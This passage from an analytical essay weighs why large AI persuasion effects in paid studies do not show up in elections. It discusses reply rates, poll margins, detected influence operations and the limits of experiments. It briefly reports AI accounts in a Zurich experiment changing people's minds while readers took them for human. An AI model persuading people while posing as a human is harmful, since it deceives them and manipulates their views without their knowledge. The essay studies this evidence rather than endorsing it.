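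The election evidence is the weakest part of the case. An AI-generated advert is a one-way message, whereas the large effects in paid studies come from conversations. Polls can also be wrong for reasons unrelated to persuasion, such as a wrong guess about who will vote. Nobody knows how Republicans would have done without the adverts, so we can't conclude from a poor result that the adverts failed.

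A very persuasive chatbot could have no visible effect on an election if few voters reply to it. Suppose a campaign texts 100,000 voters, 1.7% reply, and the chatbot changes the vote of one in ten of those who do. The one-in-ten figure is invented and probably generous. The campaign would gain 170 votes, or 0.17% of the people it texted. A typical poll of 1,000 people couldn't detect a change that small, because its margin of error is about 3 points.

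The influence operations are better evidence, because their operators were determined and willing to lie. But the scale measures whether posts reach a real audience, and an account without readers can't persuade anyone, however good its arguments are. OpenAI can also report only the operations it detects, and it is more likely to miss those that pass for ordinary conversation. The accounts in the Zurich experiment, for example, appear to have changed people's minds while their readers took them for human.

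Another explanation is that few people have seriously tried. Campaigns were still experimenting with chatbots in October 2026, and hiring a vendor for text messages falls far short of building a system around the methods that worked in the paid studies. This explanation becomes less convincing with each election in which campaigns have the tools and still achieve little with them.

Linch also suggests that experiments may understate what the models can do, because researchers face practical and ethical limits and their results appear months after companies have released better models. If so, the gap between paid studies and the world outside them is even larger than it looks, and reach has to explain more of it. But untested abilities aren't evidence that a model is persuasive, so this argument justifies uncertainty more than alarm.

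Simon accepts that models are persuasive but expects their influence to stay limited, because he thinks getting people's attention and changing views they already hold are harder than persuading people who are listening. Hackenburg and colleagues, whose experiments provide the strongest evidence of persuasive ability, largely agree about reach. They note that the amount of content people see varies far more than the persuasiveness of that content, and that platforms may make it harder for automated accounts to contact anyone. They also point out that hundreds of millions of people already start conversations with chatbots every week, some of them about politics. The companies that run these chatbots therefore have much less trouble getting people's attention than a campaign does.

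Part of the dispute is therefore about what counts as persuasion. Tadepalli and Linch include getting people to listen. By that standard, a model that persuades people in a 14-minute chat but gets replies from 1.7% of voters is not yet a great persuader. The paid studies use a narrower standard. The lack of visible influence is only weak evidence against their results, because most of the people campaigns and propagandists wanted to persuade never had the conversation.
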